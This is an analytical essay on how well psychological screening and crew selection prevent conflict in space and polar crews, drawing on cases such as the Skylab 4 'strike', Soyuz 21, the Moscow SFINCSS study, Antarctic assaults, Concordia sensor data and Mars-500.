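Chance remains a serious possible explanation, given only 65 astronauts and perhaps 17 exceptional winterers. But the value of ambition, like that of openness, seems to change with the setting. Ambition counted against American winterers, but Goerke and colleagues note that astronauts consistently have a lot of it, and the Institute of Medicine's committee reports that ambitious people adapted better than their peers in submarines and on real and simulated space missions. Musson and Helmreich's *Baseline personality comparisons between astronauts and Antarctic personnel*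 compares astronauts and finalists with Australian and Norwegian polar staff to examine how far findings from one group apply to another.

Differences in the jobs and the judges seem the most likely explanation, though the samples are too small to rule out chance. Until someone measures openness in crews doing the job, selectors have no good reason to favour high or low scorers.

### What a fairly good screen does

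Even with perfect validation data, the tests would make many mistakes. Two examples with invented numbers illustrate how many.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 5% of them would break down on a mission. A psychiatric screen catches 60% of those people and wrongly flags 20% of the others. The agency rejects everyone the screen flags.

| | Would break down | Would cope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 30 | 190 | 220 |
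| Accepted | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 people rejected, 190 were sound, so about six of every seven rejections were mistakes. Because sound applicants outnumber vulnerable ones 19 to 1, a modest error rate among the sound produces more rejections than a good detection rate among the vulnerable.

The screen is still useful because it roughly halves the breakdown rate, to 20 in 780 accepted candidates, or 2.6%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breakdown in a crew of four falls from about 19% to about 10%.

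NASA's screen has historically rejected only about 2% of candidates, compared with 22% in the example. If 5% of candidates were vulnerable and the screen rejected only vulnerable people, 3.1% of those who passed would still be vulnerable. So either the applicants who reach the interview are much healthier than those in the example, or the interview passes most of the vulnerable ones.

Flight experience is unlikely to show whether screening works, because an agency would have to fly nearly 1,000 screened people and nearly 1,000 unscreened ones to tell a rate of 5% from a rate of 2.6% with reasonable confidence.

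### The best of a thousand

Suppose an agency uses a select-in test with a predictive validity of 0.3 to find the best of 1,000 healthy candidates. The top score among 1,000 people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives an expected performance of about one standard deviation above average. The top scorer has about a 15% chance of performing below average, and about 240 of the other 999 candidates would, on average, have done better.

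If the agency takes the top ten instead, their expected performance is a little lower, at about 0.8 standard deviations above average, and about two of them will probably be below average. But the chance that the ten as a group will be below average is less than 1%, so an agency that hires a whole class can rely on the class being above average.

Agencies can tolerate these error rates because they have far more good applicants than places. *NASA Astronaut Selection 2009* (Holland, Sipes and colleagues, 2011) reports that NASA received 3,535 applications and took only 113 people further. NASA loses little by turning away 190 sound people if hundreds of others are just as good, whereas a single breakdown in orbit could end a mission. Most of the harm falls on the rejected applicants, each of whom may lose a career over a false alarm.

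Screening becomes less worthwhile as the surplus of applicants shrinks. If the agency in the first example needed 900 people instead of ten, it would have to accept 120 of those the screen had flagged, and the breakdown rate would fall only from 5% to about 4%. The US Navy was closer to this position when it chose electronics technicians for its small Antarctic stations.

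## What conflicts have screened crews had?

Several crews whose members had passed some form of screening have had serious conflicts, ranging from an argument about a work schedule to a stabbing. These cases don't show how common such conflicts are, because crews that get along are rarely written about.

Medical records don't show how often crews had conflicts. NASA's evidence report on psychiatric risks counts nine behavioural signs or symptoms during the first 40 expeditions to the space station, or 0.62 per person-year, compared with about 2.8 on the Shuttle. But the count uses only flight surgeons' records, not those of the psychologists who support the crews. Two people may also stop speaking to each other without either having symptoms. Landon and colleagues report many instances of friction in station astronauts' journals, and NASA's *Behavioral Health Mishaps* (2023), a brief on past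 incidents, warns that the true number of incidents may be higher because astronauts are reluctant to report them.

### The Skylab "strike"

Gerald Carr, Edward Gibson and William Pogue were the third and last crew of Skylab, the first American space station. They arrived in November 1973 and stayed for 84 days, a record at the time. (NASA called their flight Skylab 4 because it counted the launch of the empty station as the first.) None of them had been to space. NASA had hired them in the mid-1960s, after it dropped Project Mercury's exhaustive psychological testing.

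Their flight is famous for a strike. In August 1976 the journalist Henry Cooper wrote in *The New Yorker* that the crew had gone on "a sort of sitdown strike" about halfway through and had done what they liked for a day. In a book published the same year he dropped the "sort of" and put the strike at the end of the sixth week. A Harvard Business School case study from 1980 gave the date as 27 December 1973 and said that the crew had turned off the radio. Others have retold the story since. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Mutiny in Space*, a day of silence leads to a compromise with the ground, and a column in the Los Angeles Times (2015) discusses what workers could learn from the strike. (Not much, since few of them can stop work worth millions of dollars a day by switching off a radio.)

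NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 “Strike” in Space* compares the strike story with the transcripts of the radio traffic. On 27 December the crew ran medical tests, observed the Sun for seven and a half hours and sent down three television broadcasts. They had also worked for part of the previous day, which was a scheduled day off. On Christmas Day Skylab was out of range of every tracking station for a full orbit of about 90 minutes, and on 28 December a technical fault at the Madagascar station kept mission control from reaching the crew. Cooper gave no source for the strike, and neither he nor the Harvard authors interviewed the astronauts. The date of the strike may simply have been calculated by counting six weeks from the launch on 16 November, which gives 27 December.

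The astronauts also denied that there had been a strike, although their accounts differ from NASA's in some details. Astronomy's *Was there really a “mutiny” aboard the Skylab space station?* quotes Gibson, who blamed a mistake that led the crew to miss a call from the ground. NASA's historians don't mention a missed call. The National Space Society quotes Carr saying they "finally reached a point where we just had to take a day off", which sounds like more than an ordinary rest day. The three exhausted men probably took a rest that was mostly due to them and missed a radio call around the same time. The transcripts show no refusal to work, and they are far better evidence than an unsourced story.

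The crew did have a dispute with mission control over its workload, though. Managers had provisionally extended the mission from 56 days to 84, raised the daily exercise time by half and added observations of a newly discovered comet, which required two more spacewalks. The previous crew had become very productive by the end of its stay, and planners scheduled the new crew as if it had already adapted too. For several weeks mission control did not act on the crew's requests for a lighter load. On 30 December the two sides discussed the problem in three ten-minute radio sessions. The crew asked for protected days off, more time between tasks and no exercise straight after meals. Their productivity then rose, and they completed more science than planned.

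Personality tests could not have prevented this dispute, because most of the fault lay in the timetable, as the flight director Neil Hutchinson later admitted. Choosing the crew as a group might have helped. Veterans commanded both earlier Skylab crews, and a veteran might have recognised an impossible schedule sooner and had more influence in Houston. Training might also have helped. Carr says in WHYY's *Houston, we have a people problem* that nobody had prepared them for antagonism with the ground and they were "playing it by ear". An emulation running alone could still have this kind of dispute, which needs only a worker and distant people who plan the work.

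The record of such cases can be unreliable. According to NASA's 2023 brief, the Skylab 3 crew refused to perform scheduled tasks at the start of the 45th day of their mission. But Skylab 3 was the productive crew, and the radio talks took place on 30 December, the 45th day of Skylab 4. The brief probably attaches the story to the wrong flight, and it repeats the story three years after NASA's own historians rejected it.

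### Soviet crews who came home early

Boris Volynov and Vitaly Zholobov flew to the military space station Salyut 5 on Soyuz 21 in July 1976. Volynov belonged to the first group of cosmonauts, whom selectors had shut in a soundproof chamber for ten days or more. The two men were supposed to stay about 60 days but came home after 49.

RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-21 mission cut short by mysterious illness* gives the fullest account of the mission, much of it from Volynov. The work took longer than planned, so the men gave up free time and sleep to finish it, and alarms often woke them. Around mid-August the power failed, leaving them in total darkness and without news from the ground until they restarted the station step by step. On 19 August, in the seventh week, Volynov reported that Zholobov had a severe headache. Nausea and vomiting followed, and Zholobov mostly stopped working. The doctors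 found nothing wrong in his medical data, including a special heart test. Both men had noticed a bad smell, and Zholobov suspected that toxic propellant was leaking into the cabin, but engineers ruled this out. Mission managers ordered the crew home.

Volynov blamed the power failure, overwork and lack of sleep. Flight International later reported that Russia had attributed the evacuation to the men's "psychological incompatibility". NASA's evidence report notes that no later crew noticed the smell and suggests that two men who weren't getting along may have shared a delusion. These explanations could all be partly true. But Volynov's detailed account doesn't mention a quarrel, though a commander might have good reasons to leave one out. The reports of a quarrel are brief and don't describe what it was about. The evidence may not support anything more specific than NASA's brief, which says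 that the flight reportedly ended because of unspecified "interpersonal issues".

The same brief lists "Salyut 5" as a separate evacuation, with conflict as a main cause. According to the Soviet report *Basic Results of the Medical Research*, only two crews lived on Salyut 5, and the second crew stayed for 18 days in February 1977, so the two entries almost certainly describe one event. The brief also blames conflict for the early end of Soyuz TM-2, a 1987 flight to the space station Mir. But that return is usually attributed to an irregular heartbeat in one of the two cosmonauts, and the other man stayed in orbit for months longer. NASA's list of three evacuations therefore comes down to two, one doubtful and one with a medical explanation.

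Soviet selectors could hardly have foreseen the trouble on Soyuz 21. By isolating a man in a quiet room for ten days, they could learn little about how he would cope in his seventh week of overwork, after a power failure that could have killed him.

Anatoly Berezovoy and Valentin Lebedev, a better-documented pair, finished their mission, spending 211 days on Salyut 7 in 1982, then a record. Lebedev published his diary, and daviddarling.info, a reference site, quotes the entry for 11 July, two months into the flight: "We silently pass each other, feeling offended." In the diary excerpts in Berezovoy (2015), in *Cosmonaut Diaries*, Berezovoy describes hunting through the station for his missing colleague and finding him asleep in a heated spacesuit, and says they were too busy to suffer from isolation. He began his diary for his wife and children, and a magazine chose the excerpts after his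 death, so they don't contradict Lebedev's account. But a reader with only Berezovoy's excerpts would think the crew was happy.

The homeostat, the Soviet compatibility test, can show whether two people work well together, as Berezovoy and Lebedev plainly did, but not whether they will still want to talk to each other after two months.

### An American on Mir

John Blaha arrived on Mir in September 1996. NASA had selected him in 1980, when its psychiatric screening consisted of two interviews, and he had since flown on the Shuttle four times, twice as commander. He had trained for Mir with two Russian cosmonauts, but shortly before their launch Russian doctors found a heart problem in the commander, and the programme replaced both men. Blaha was therefore the only American in a crew he hardly knew. He later spoke openly about becoming depressed and feeling cut off in his first weeks. He recovered,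 partly by changing his routine and his expectations, and completed a stay of about four months.

The best evidence selectors had about Blaha was his record on flights of no more than two weeks. They might have learned more from a longer test, but they had no control over the late change of crew, which undid whatever compatibility the original three had built up in training. Someone choosing a whole crew for Mars would need to consider how it would function if a doctor removed one member a week before launch.

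Blaha's case is public because he chose to talk about it. Other incidents on Mir are known only from hints. In an interview cited in NASA's evidence report, one of the agency's psychiatrists described rage in early Mir crews and attributed it to monotonous surroundings and poor communication, but the report doesn't identify the people or say what they did. Jerry Linenger, who followed Blaha, wrote that he amused himself by floating up silently behind a crewmate and waiting for him to turn round and gasp. NASA's reviewers class this as a mild form of deviant behaviour.

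### New Year's Eve in Moscow

In 1999 and 2000, the Institute of Biomedical Problems ran an isolation study in Moscow called SFINCSS (Simulated Flight of International Crew on Space Station). Four Russian men lived in a sealed chamber for 240 days. In December 1999, three men, from Austria, Japan and Russia, and a Canadian woman, the health researcher Judith Lapierre, moved into a connected chamber for 110 days. The volunteers had medical and psychological checks beforehand.

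At a New Year's Eve party two of the long-stay Russians fought, leaving blood on the walls. Lapierre complained that the commander of the Russian crew had then tried to kiss her against her will, out of sight of the cameras. The international crew protested to the organisers, and the Japanese member left the study early. The crews closed the hatch between their chambers, and the others completed their stay.

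Nobody disputes the fight or the complaint, but the participants disagreed about what they meant. Lapierre saw violence followed by harassment, and thought the organisers had failed to take it seriously. People on the Russian side described the fight as a private matter that the two men had settled, and the attempted kiss as a cultural misunderstanding. The record doesn't resolve this, because it consists largely of press interviews and scientific papers, some by people who had run the study or lived in it. "Cultural misunderstanding" is a weak defence if, as Lapierre said, she had made her refusal clear.

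The crews differed in nationality, language and how long they had already been inside, and each difference divided the volunteers into the same groups. Researchers call this kind of split a faultline. Testing volunteers one at a time can't detect it, because it exists only between people. Selectors could have asked how each man thought he should treat a female colleague, and space agencies now assess cross-cultural skills, but candidates soon learn the right answers to such questions. Clear rules of conduct, and organisers willing to enforce them that night, would probably have helped more.

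### Violence in Antarctica

On 9 October 2018, an engineer at Bellingshausen, a Russian station on an island off the Antarctic Peninsula, stabbed a welder in the chest. The welder was flown to Chile and survived. Police in St Petersburg arrested the engineer when he got home, and early in 2019 a court closed the case after the two men reconciled. The motive is unclear. The popular story that the welder kept giving away the endings of books comes from tabloids, and other reports mention drink and a taunt. Little is public about how the Russian programme screened the men, but the press described both as experienced polar workers. Experience is usually good evidence that a person can cope with an Antarctic winter, so selectors who relied on it would have had no reason to reject either man.

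The screening for SANAE IV, South Africa's Antarctic station, is better documented. In *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on Sunday Times article related to Antarctica*, the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment says every candidate for interview undergoes an independent psychometric analysis of whether they can cope with isolation and live with others in a confined space. The department also looks into candidates' medical history and past relationships, and the chosen team trains together before it leaves.

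The nine members of the 2025 team left Cape Town on 1 February for a stay of about 13 months. On 27 February the department received a report that one of them had assaulted another. A team member alleged much more in an email that the South African *Sunday Times* published in part. ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* quotes the writer as "constantly wondering if I might become the next victim", and says the accused man had allegedly made a death threat. RNZ (2025) reports that CNN could not confirm the email's contents.

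In a statement on 17 March, reported in SAnews' *Zero-tolerance for misconduct on SA Antarctica base*, the department said it had opened disciplinary proceedings over the alleged assault and was investigating allegations of sexual harassment, but that reports of a sexual assault were incorrect. The accused had apologised in writing to the victim and agreed to a further psychological evaluation, and counsellors were speaking to the team almost daily from South Africa. Dion George, the minister responsible, confirmed to journalists that an assault had taken place. He described it as an argument between the man and the team leader that had escalated, according to Report Focus News (2025), and saw no need to evacuate anyone. Al Jazeera's *South Africa's Antarctica Base Hit By Assault Claims* reports that officials traced the argument to a change in the work schedule. The South African National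 Antarctic Programme (SANAP) sent a relief team in late December 2025. The department doesn't appear to have published the results of its inquiries.

Whether better selection would have helped depends on which account is right. If one man lost his temper once over a schedule, no test could have predicted it with any confidence, although a measure of hostility, the trait that most consistently predicts trouble in Antarctic crews, might have lowered his ranking. If his behaviour had been getting steadily worse, as the email alleged, then four weeks were enough for it to show, and a few weeks of living together in South Africa might have revealed it while the department could still replace him. The Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025) also claims that people had raised concerns about him while a ship could still have taken him home. The department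 maintains that all was in order when the ship left Cape Town and that it would have replaced anyone who had to be sent back. If the newspaper's claim is true, the problem was a failure to act on a warning, which no questionnaire would have fixed.

### A jar of Nutella

Serious rifts can also start over very small things. Steve Kozlowski, a psychologist who studies crews for NASA, gives an example in the Association for Psychological Science's *Teams in Space*. Volunteers in a simulated long space mission had a fixed supply of Nutella for the whole mission, and one of them ate more than a fair share and refused to admit it. The quarrel nearly split the group for good and hurt its work for the rest of the project. Kozlowski had only heard about the incident and doesn't name the simulation, so some details may be embellished.

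The refusal to own up probably did more damage than the missing Nutella. People who share a habitat can't avoid someone they suspect of lying to them, and they have little else to distract them. Interviewers ask candidates about past mistakes to see whether they take responsibility, but someone who is candid about an old failure at work may still lie about taking food. Giving each person a separate jar would have prevented the conflict more cheaply and reliably than any test.

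### Passengers who skipped the screening

None of these cases includes a comparison with similar, unscreened people. The closest comparison is with payload specialists, whom NASA flew on the Shuttle to run particular experiments. They had to pass a physical examination but didn't go through astronaut selection or full astronaut training.

Taylor Wang, a physicist, flew in April 1985 with a fluids experiment that he had spent two years preparing. It failed on the second day. When mission control refused him time to repair it, he said he was "not going back" to Earth. His crewmates defused the crisis by taking over some of his other tasks so that he could work on the repair. NASA's brief describes what seems to be the same event, but adds that the crew feared the despondent man might open a hatch and that NASA fitted locks as a result. According to NASA's evidence report, Wang's threat was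 probably only one reason for the locks. Another was a payload specialist who kept asking how the hatch worked but turned out to be merely curious. Later in 1985, the commander Brewster Shaw padlocked the hatch on his own initiative because he didn't know one of his passengers well, though he afterwards called the man a "great guy".

Payload specialists have reported more psychological difficulties in flight than career astronauts have. This could mean that NASA's selection works, but the astronauts' longer training could explain it equally well. Career astronauts also had more reason to hide difficulties, because admitting them could lose them their next flight, while payload specialists rarely flew twice. Some of the difficulties may have come from being distrusted by crewmates, some of whom padlocked the hatch because of them.

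## Why do well-chosen crews get worse over time?

Even without violence or anyone leaving early, a crew can deteriorate as people sleep badly, grow irritable and stop going to one another for help. Palinkas and colleagues analysed the records of 657 American winterers who had rated themselves on ten symptoms, such as feeling lonely, waking at night and being easily annoyed. Their average score rose from 7.2 early in the winter to 9.1 near the end, although every man had passed the Navy's screening.

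There are three obvious explanations for this kind of decline, and they predict different things.

- Some crew members were vulnerable from the start, and the screening missed them. In that case a few people should account for most of the trouble, and they should be the same people all the way through.
- Everyone is fine individually, but the mix is bad. Then two crews of similar people in the same building should fare differently.
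- The setting wears almost anyone down. Then most members of most crews should decline, probably at about the same stage.

A well-chosen crew may get worse because some members are vulnerable, because the members are a poor mix, or because the setting wears everyone down. All three could be true at once, but selectors would like to know how much each contributes. Better tests of individuals would help only with vulnerable members, and choosing crews as groups would help only with the mix. No selection method can do much about the setting.

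### Sensors at Concordia

Cantisani and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, following the Concordia crew of 12 through one winter. In months 1, 3, 6 and 9, crew members wore small sensors around their necks for two weeks, then answered questionnaires about that period. The sensors recorded a contact whenever two people faced each other within about a metre and a half. Wall sensors recorded which rooms people used.

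Two crew members left for medical reasons after the first round, so at most ten people could answer all four. To include the incomplete answers, the researchers fitted a straight-line trend to each measure. The table gives the estimated change from one round to the next.

| Measure | Scale | Change per round | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 20 to 80 | +2.42 | 0.85 to 4.01 |
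| Belief that others are watching or gossiping about you | 16 to 80 | +1.35 | 0.07 to 3.11 |
| Belief that others mean you harm | 16 to 80 | +2.35 | 0.33 to 4.52 |
| Conflict in the crew | 1 to 5 | +0.35 | 0.19 to 0.53 |
| Cohesion | 1 to 5 | −0.42 | −0.59 to −0.27 |
| Own performance, self-rated | 1 to 5 | −0.24 | −0.48 to −0.07 |

Between the first round and the last, that comes to about 1.3 points less cohesion and one point more conflict, which are large changes on a five-point scale. (This assumes that the model counted time in rounds. If it had counted months, cohesion would have fallen by 3.4 points out of a possible 4.)

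The evidence on suspicion is weaker. A simpler comparison of the four rounds, using only people with complete answers, found no significant change in either kind of suspicious belief. The researchers then compared months 3 and 6 because the graph seemed to rise there. The average score for feeling watched rose from 18.5 to 22.4. They report a p-value of 0.03, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The spread of scores also more than doubled between those months, so a few people probably changed a lot while others hardly changed.

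One person scored above 40, in the severe range, on both kinds of suspicion. The researchers doubted that anyone so suspicious could have functioned in such a close team, so they repeated the comparison without this person and still found the rise. The severe scores may be the most important result for selectors, though, because unless the answers weren't serious, someone who had passed rigorous screening went on to report severe paranoia during the mission.

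In rounds when the sensors recorded more face-to-face contact than was usual for a crew member, that person also tended to report more conflict, more suspicion and poorer performance. Cantisani and colleagues suggest that close confinement, rather than isolation itself, may strain a crew.

That may be right, but the correlation can't show it. A sensor records an argument in the same way as a friendly chat, so conflict could be causing the contact. Lonely or mistrustful people might also seek out company and find it disappointing. Or something else could cause both. If the heating failed, for example, half the crew might spend a fortnight in the same room and argue more. The researchers raise most of these possibilities.

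The paper is also inconsistent about whether contact rose or fell. Its sensor results show people spending less time in contact in month 9 than in month 1, but according to its discussion, contact tended to increase. If contact rose, it may have correlated with conflict only because both grew as the winter went on. A fall would make the correlation more impressive, because the passage of time would have worked against it. Some of the recorded decrease may not be real, because about 40% of the daily records from people's sensors showed no contact, compared with about 10% for the wall sensors. The station's doctor noticed that some people took their sensors off on purpose, sometimes while they were avoiding company.

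The Italian crew members also spent more and more of their time with each other, as did the French, most clearly in month 9. The sensors can't distinguish friendship from shared shifts, and people who share a language have an obvious reason to sit together when they are tired.

Overall, the trends fit the idea that the setting wears people down. But all 12 people shared the same leader, quarrels and winter, so the study effectively has a sample of one crew, as its authors acknowledge. Another crew might not decline. *Genomic and physiological resilience in extreme environments* found no change in anxiety or positive mood among about 11 people during a long stay in isolation and confinement.

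### Three winters at the South Pole

Palinkas and colleagues tested whether the mix of people matters by comparing the crews that wintered at the South Pole from 1992 to 1994, all of which lived in the same building and did the same work. Crew members filled in a mood questionnaire every month. At the end of each winter, they sorted cards with one another's names into piles according to who spent time with whom, and the researchers used the piles to work out each crew's social structure.

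One crew had split into three groups of five, named Biomed, the Library and the Bar after the places where they spent their free time. Six other people belonged to none of them. In another crew, 16 people saw themselves as a single group, five more kept close ties to it and six were more independent. The third crew had one fairly unified group that contained smaller ones.

Throughout the winter, the crew with three cliques reported more tension, depression and anger than the crew with a single core, and the hybrid crew was roughly in between. The differences in tension and depression were statistically significant, but the difference in anger was just short of significance (p = 0.053).

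These tests treat the crew members as independent of one another, but there were only three crews. If a crew's social structure had nothing to do with its mood, three crews would still fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The direction of cause is also uncertain. The split crew was unhappier throughout the winter, and the card sorting took place only at the end, so unhappiness may have caused the crew to break into cliques.

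In *Informal Social Roles and the Evolution and Stability of Social Networks*, Johnson, Palinkas and Boster describe in more detail what are apparently the same three crews, A, B and C. Crew C began the winter with one person who organised dinners and parties and connected the scientists with the tradespeople. Around midwinter this person withdrew from most social life because of harassment, mainly by one other crew member. Nobody took over the role, and by October the crew had split, mostly into scientists and tradespeople.

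Crew A had three such organisers and more leisure activities than either of the other crews. It also had a clown, named as such by more than two-thirds of the crew, who was friendly with both scientists and tradespeople. Johnson and colleagues call having more than one person in a role "role redundancy", and they argue that a crew needs spare people for its informal jobs as well as its official ones.

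A selector could hardly have predicted who would fill these roles. Johnson and colleagues also describe a salmon-fishing camp in Alaska, where a strike left the men of two bunkhouses idle for half of a four-week season. One fisherman became the camp's jester, and the others held a mock funeral for him and buried him in the tundra. The joking brought the two bunkhouses together. He was the worst fisherman in the camp, so anyone choosing the crew by skill would have dropped him first.

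The differences between the South Pole crews are the best evidence here that the mix of people matters, because the station, the work and the length of isolation were nearly the same each year. But the account of crew C also supports the idea that one vulnerable or difficult person can harm a crew. If screening had rejected the main harasser, the organiser might have carried on and the crew might have stayed together.

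### Two men out of six

Mars-500 was a simulated trip to Mars in which six men lived in a sealed 550-cubic-metre facility in Moscow for 520 days from June 2010. Each week, every man reported whether he had had a conflict with a crewmate or with mission control. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) lists 41 reported conflicts with mission control and eight between crewmates. Two of the six men, identified as *e* and *f*, reported 85% of the total.

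The men who reported conflicts didn't necessarily cause them. Before the mission, the crew took a test of how strongly they tended to present themselves in a good light. Crew member *e* scored 25 out of 100, while the other five scored between 56 and 81, so he may simply have been the most honest. Honesty can't explain *f*'s reports, because he shared the highest score. He had increasing trouble falling asleep as the mission went on, and he made 64% of the crew's lapses on a weekly test of attention. Chronic lack of sleep could have made him quarrelsome.

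Basner and colleagues found that stable differences between the men accounted for an average of 55% of the variation in their self-reports. Three of them reported no symptoms on any of 74 weekly depression questionnaires, while *e* reported symptoms in 93% of weeks. These results suggest that the trouble lies in particular people, but some of the 55% must come from habits of answering. A man who always marks his stress near the bottom of the scale will look calmer than one who marks it in the middle, even if they feel the same. The data on sleep and attention are better evidence because they come from wrist sensors and reaction times, and *f* stood out on both.

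The problems mostly appeared fairly early and then persisted, so Basner and colleagues think a much shorter trial might reveal who is vulnerable. It would probably still have to last longer than the week for which Japan's space agency has confined its applicants. Changes in sleep timing, for example, began in the first few months of Mars-500. One man drifted on to a 25-hour day and another took long daytime naps. For a fifth of the mission, at least one of them was asleep while the rest of the crew was awake, or awake while the rest slept. Neither man complained of distress, but both would have been difficult to work with in an emergency.

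Some people get better over a winter. Among the 657 Antarctic winterers, symptoms increased in 63% of the men, stayed the same in 8.5% and decreased in 28.4%. The men who improved differed from those who got worse on only three of the personality scales and social needs that Palinkas and colleagues had measured at screening. They had less need to include other people in what they did, to be included by others and to show affection.

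The result makes sense, because a man who wants little company loses less when he is cut off from it. The three scales come from the same questionnaire and show effects in the same direction, so chance is less likely to explain them. But the effect is tiny, since the strongest of the three corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, or 1% of the variation. Some of the 28.4% probably improved only because they had filled in the first questionnaire during a bad week.

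These men may have been suited to the way winter crews generally behave. At the South Pole, people sought and gave less and less advice as the winter went on. Palinkas and colleagues think winterers adapt by learning not to rely on one another. But in a crew of people who need nobody, each person might adapt well while no one is willing to organise group events such as dinner parties.

### Is the third quarter the worst?

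If the setting causes the decline, crews should get worse at predictable times. The best-known proposal of this kind is the third-quarter phenomenon, which Robert Bechtel and Amy Berning described in 1991. They argued that morale in isolated groups drops after the halfway point, when the novelty has gone and people have as much time left as they have already endured, and that it partly recovers near the end. They had found more accidents, assaults and absences from work in polar records of third quarters.

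If morale drops in the third quarter of a mission, whether it lasts six months or two years, planners would know when to send parcels or lighten the workload. The drop would depend on people knowing when the mission will end, so an emulated mind without an end date would have no halfway point to dread, though other things might distress it more.

The best support comes from astronauts' private journals. Stuster (2010), in *Behavioral Issues Associated With Long Duration Space Expeditions*, sorted NASA astronauts' entries from the International Space Station into 24 categories. The astronauts wrote most about work, then communications with the ground and with home, then adjusting to the conditions, and then relations between crewmates. In an earlier study of diaries kept by leaders and doctors at four French polar and island stations, group relations ranked first. The astronauts also found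 life on the station easier than they had expected.

Popular Science's *What astronaut diaries tell us about the perils of a mission* reproduces a diary entry that describes how confinement magnifies small irritations: "even things that normally wouldn't bother you much at all can bother you".

To track morale, Stuster subtracted the share of negative entries from the share of positive ones in each quarter of a mission, and he found a dip in the third. According to *Whither the Third Quarter Phenomenon?* (Kanas, Gushin and Yusupova, 2021), he later reported a third-quarter dip in 14 of 20 astronauts, and in 17 when he counted only the entries about adjustment. But he judged the graphs by eye and reported no statistical tests.

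By a rough calculation, if each astronaut were as likely to go up as down in the third quarter, 14 or more of the 20 would dip about 6% of the time, and 17 or more about 0.1% of the time. The second probability is impressively low, even though adjustment was one of 24 categories he might have singled out. But someone who expects a dip can easily see one in an uneven line of four points, so the calculation is only as reliable as the reading of the graphs.

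Kanas and colleagues think the phenomenon is not typical of space missions. Their reasons include the following:

- Kanas's own studies of 30 astronauts and cosmonauts, on missions of four to seven months to Mir and the International Space Station, found no significant differences between quarters in mood or in relations within the crew.
- A review of 26 reports on long isolation found no change in negative emotions in 13 of them, and a mixture of rises and falls in the others.
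- Several groups of researchers looked for the effect in Mars-500 and found little sign of it.

Bechtel and Berning warned that people who have heard of the third-quarter phenomenon may produce the bad patch they think researchers expect.

Crew members can describe a decline that psychological measures don't show. *During the Long Way to Mars*, whose first author was one of the six men in Mars-500, draws on the crew's interviews and his own log. In these accounts, two or three happy months gave way to gloom, spirits rose as the simulated landing approached, and monotony returned once the men realised that almost half of the time remained. This is close to the textbook third-quarter effect, but according to Kanas and colleagues, the same study's psychological measures did not show it. The weekly answers that Basner and colleagues collected showed slightly more depression in the second half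 than in the first, mostly because of crew member *e*, and fewer conflicts with mission control.

Antarctic data show a decline over time, but its timing is unclear. Mood at the South Pole from 1991 to 1994 was worse from July to October than from March to June, and it did not recover in the last quarter. In *On the Ice*, Palinkas cites this as evidence for the third-quarter phenomenon, but the same review says the usual winter symptoms peak at midwinter and ease during the third quarter, and both patterns can't be typical.

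In Antarctica, darkness and cold also change over the year. Depressive symptoms rose between late summer and midwinter at three American stations that differed in temperature and in how much they confined people indoors, which suggests that the loss of daylight matters. Yet the 657 men reported slightly fewer symptoms, apart from poor sleep, at stations that were higher or nearer the pole (correlations of about 0.10 to 0.16). Palinkas and colleagues suggest that people who seek out hard places may enjoy coping with them. Alternatively, the Navy may have sent its steadiest men to the hardest stations.

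The length of a stay alone doesn't explain the decline. In the French diaries, stays of 69 to 180 days produced more negative entries than stays of 230 to 363 days. The setting probably wears many people down, especially in polar darkness, but not on a predictable schedule, and a sizeable minority do better as the months pass.

### Faultlines and compatible crews

Selectors can't remove the darkness, but they may be able to choose a mix of people who are less likely to split into factions. The most useful idea here is the faultline, the kind of split that divided the volunteers in the Moscow chambers. A faultline is stronger when several differences divide the crew along the same line. Suppose a crew of four has two women and two men, two Americans and two Russians. If both women are American and both men are Russian, each person shares nationality and sex with one crewmate and neither with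 the other two. If there is an American woman, an American man, a Russian woman and a Russian man, each person has something in common with two of the three others. This second crew has the same number of women, men, Americans and Russians as the first, but no obvious place to split.

Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that this kind of cross-cutting discourages subgroups. *Team Composition Issues for Future Space Exploration* (Bell, Brown and colleagues, 2015) recommends testing it in isolated crews, where nobody had studied faultlines systematically. It also suggests that mission control could give important tasks to people on opposite sides of a likely split, so that they have to work together. Selectors at Concordia might apply both ideas by not choosing all the scientists from one country and all the technicians from the other.

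Bell and colleagues distinguish surface differences, such as age and nationality, from deeper ones, such as personality and values. In ordinary teams, surface differences matter less as people get to know one another, and deeper differences matter more. Deeper differences seem to gain importance in isolated crews too, but surface differences don't reliably become less important, as the Italians and French at Concordia illustrate.

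By the midpoint of Mars-105, a 105-day trial run for Mars-500, the crew of four Russians and two Europeans had begun to divide into pairs. *A Comprehensive Look Behind Team Composition for Long Duration Spaceflight* (Gangeme, Simpson and colleagues, 2023) reports that some pairs crossed national lines and that the men chose partners who seemed to share their values. The men disagreed, for instance, about the importance of pleasure and tradition. The crew also lacked clear roles and a strong leader, so shared values may have mattered more than they would have in a better-organised group.

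Similar people aren't always the best match. In experiments that isolated people in pairs, pairs of people with a strong need to dominate became more territorial over time, while pairs with one dominant and one less dominant person became less so. In a simulated spaceflight in 1990, three dominant crew members developed a lasting antagonism, and one of them became isolated. So the broad advice is to look for shared values and similar attitudes to work, but to avoid putting several people who need to be in charge in one crew. Joint training may matter as much as careful matching, since Mars-500's crew had trained together beforehand, whereas the crews of the Moscow study with the New Year's Eve fight had not.

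Gangeme and colleagues warn that a very cohesive crew can fall into groupthink, in which people who value harmony stop questioning one another's decisions. Such a crew may also direct its anger at outsiders. The Mars-500 crew had 41 conflicts with mission control and eight among themselves, which could partly reflect this. Relationships within a crew can also change after selection. During missions at HI-SEAS, a Mars-like habitat in Hawaii, at least one couple formed and broke up, which distressed the rest of the crew. At least one other couple stayed together and had a steadying influence.

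The evidence for all this advice is thin. Bell and colleagues searched more than 400 articles and found 28 with data on the composition of isolated crews. Most of these studies were small and correlational, and some described a single crew. National diversity was associated with more tension in some studies, but in a comparison of ten space missions and similar expeditions, nationally mixed crews had less aggression and rule-breaking.

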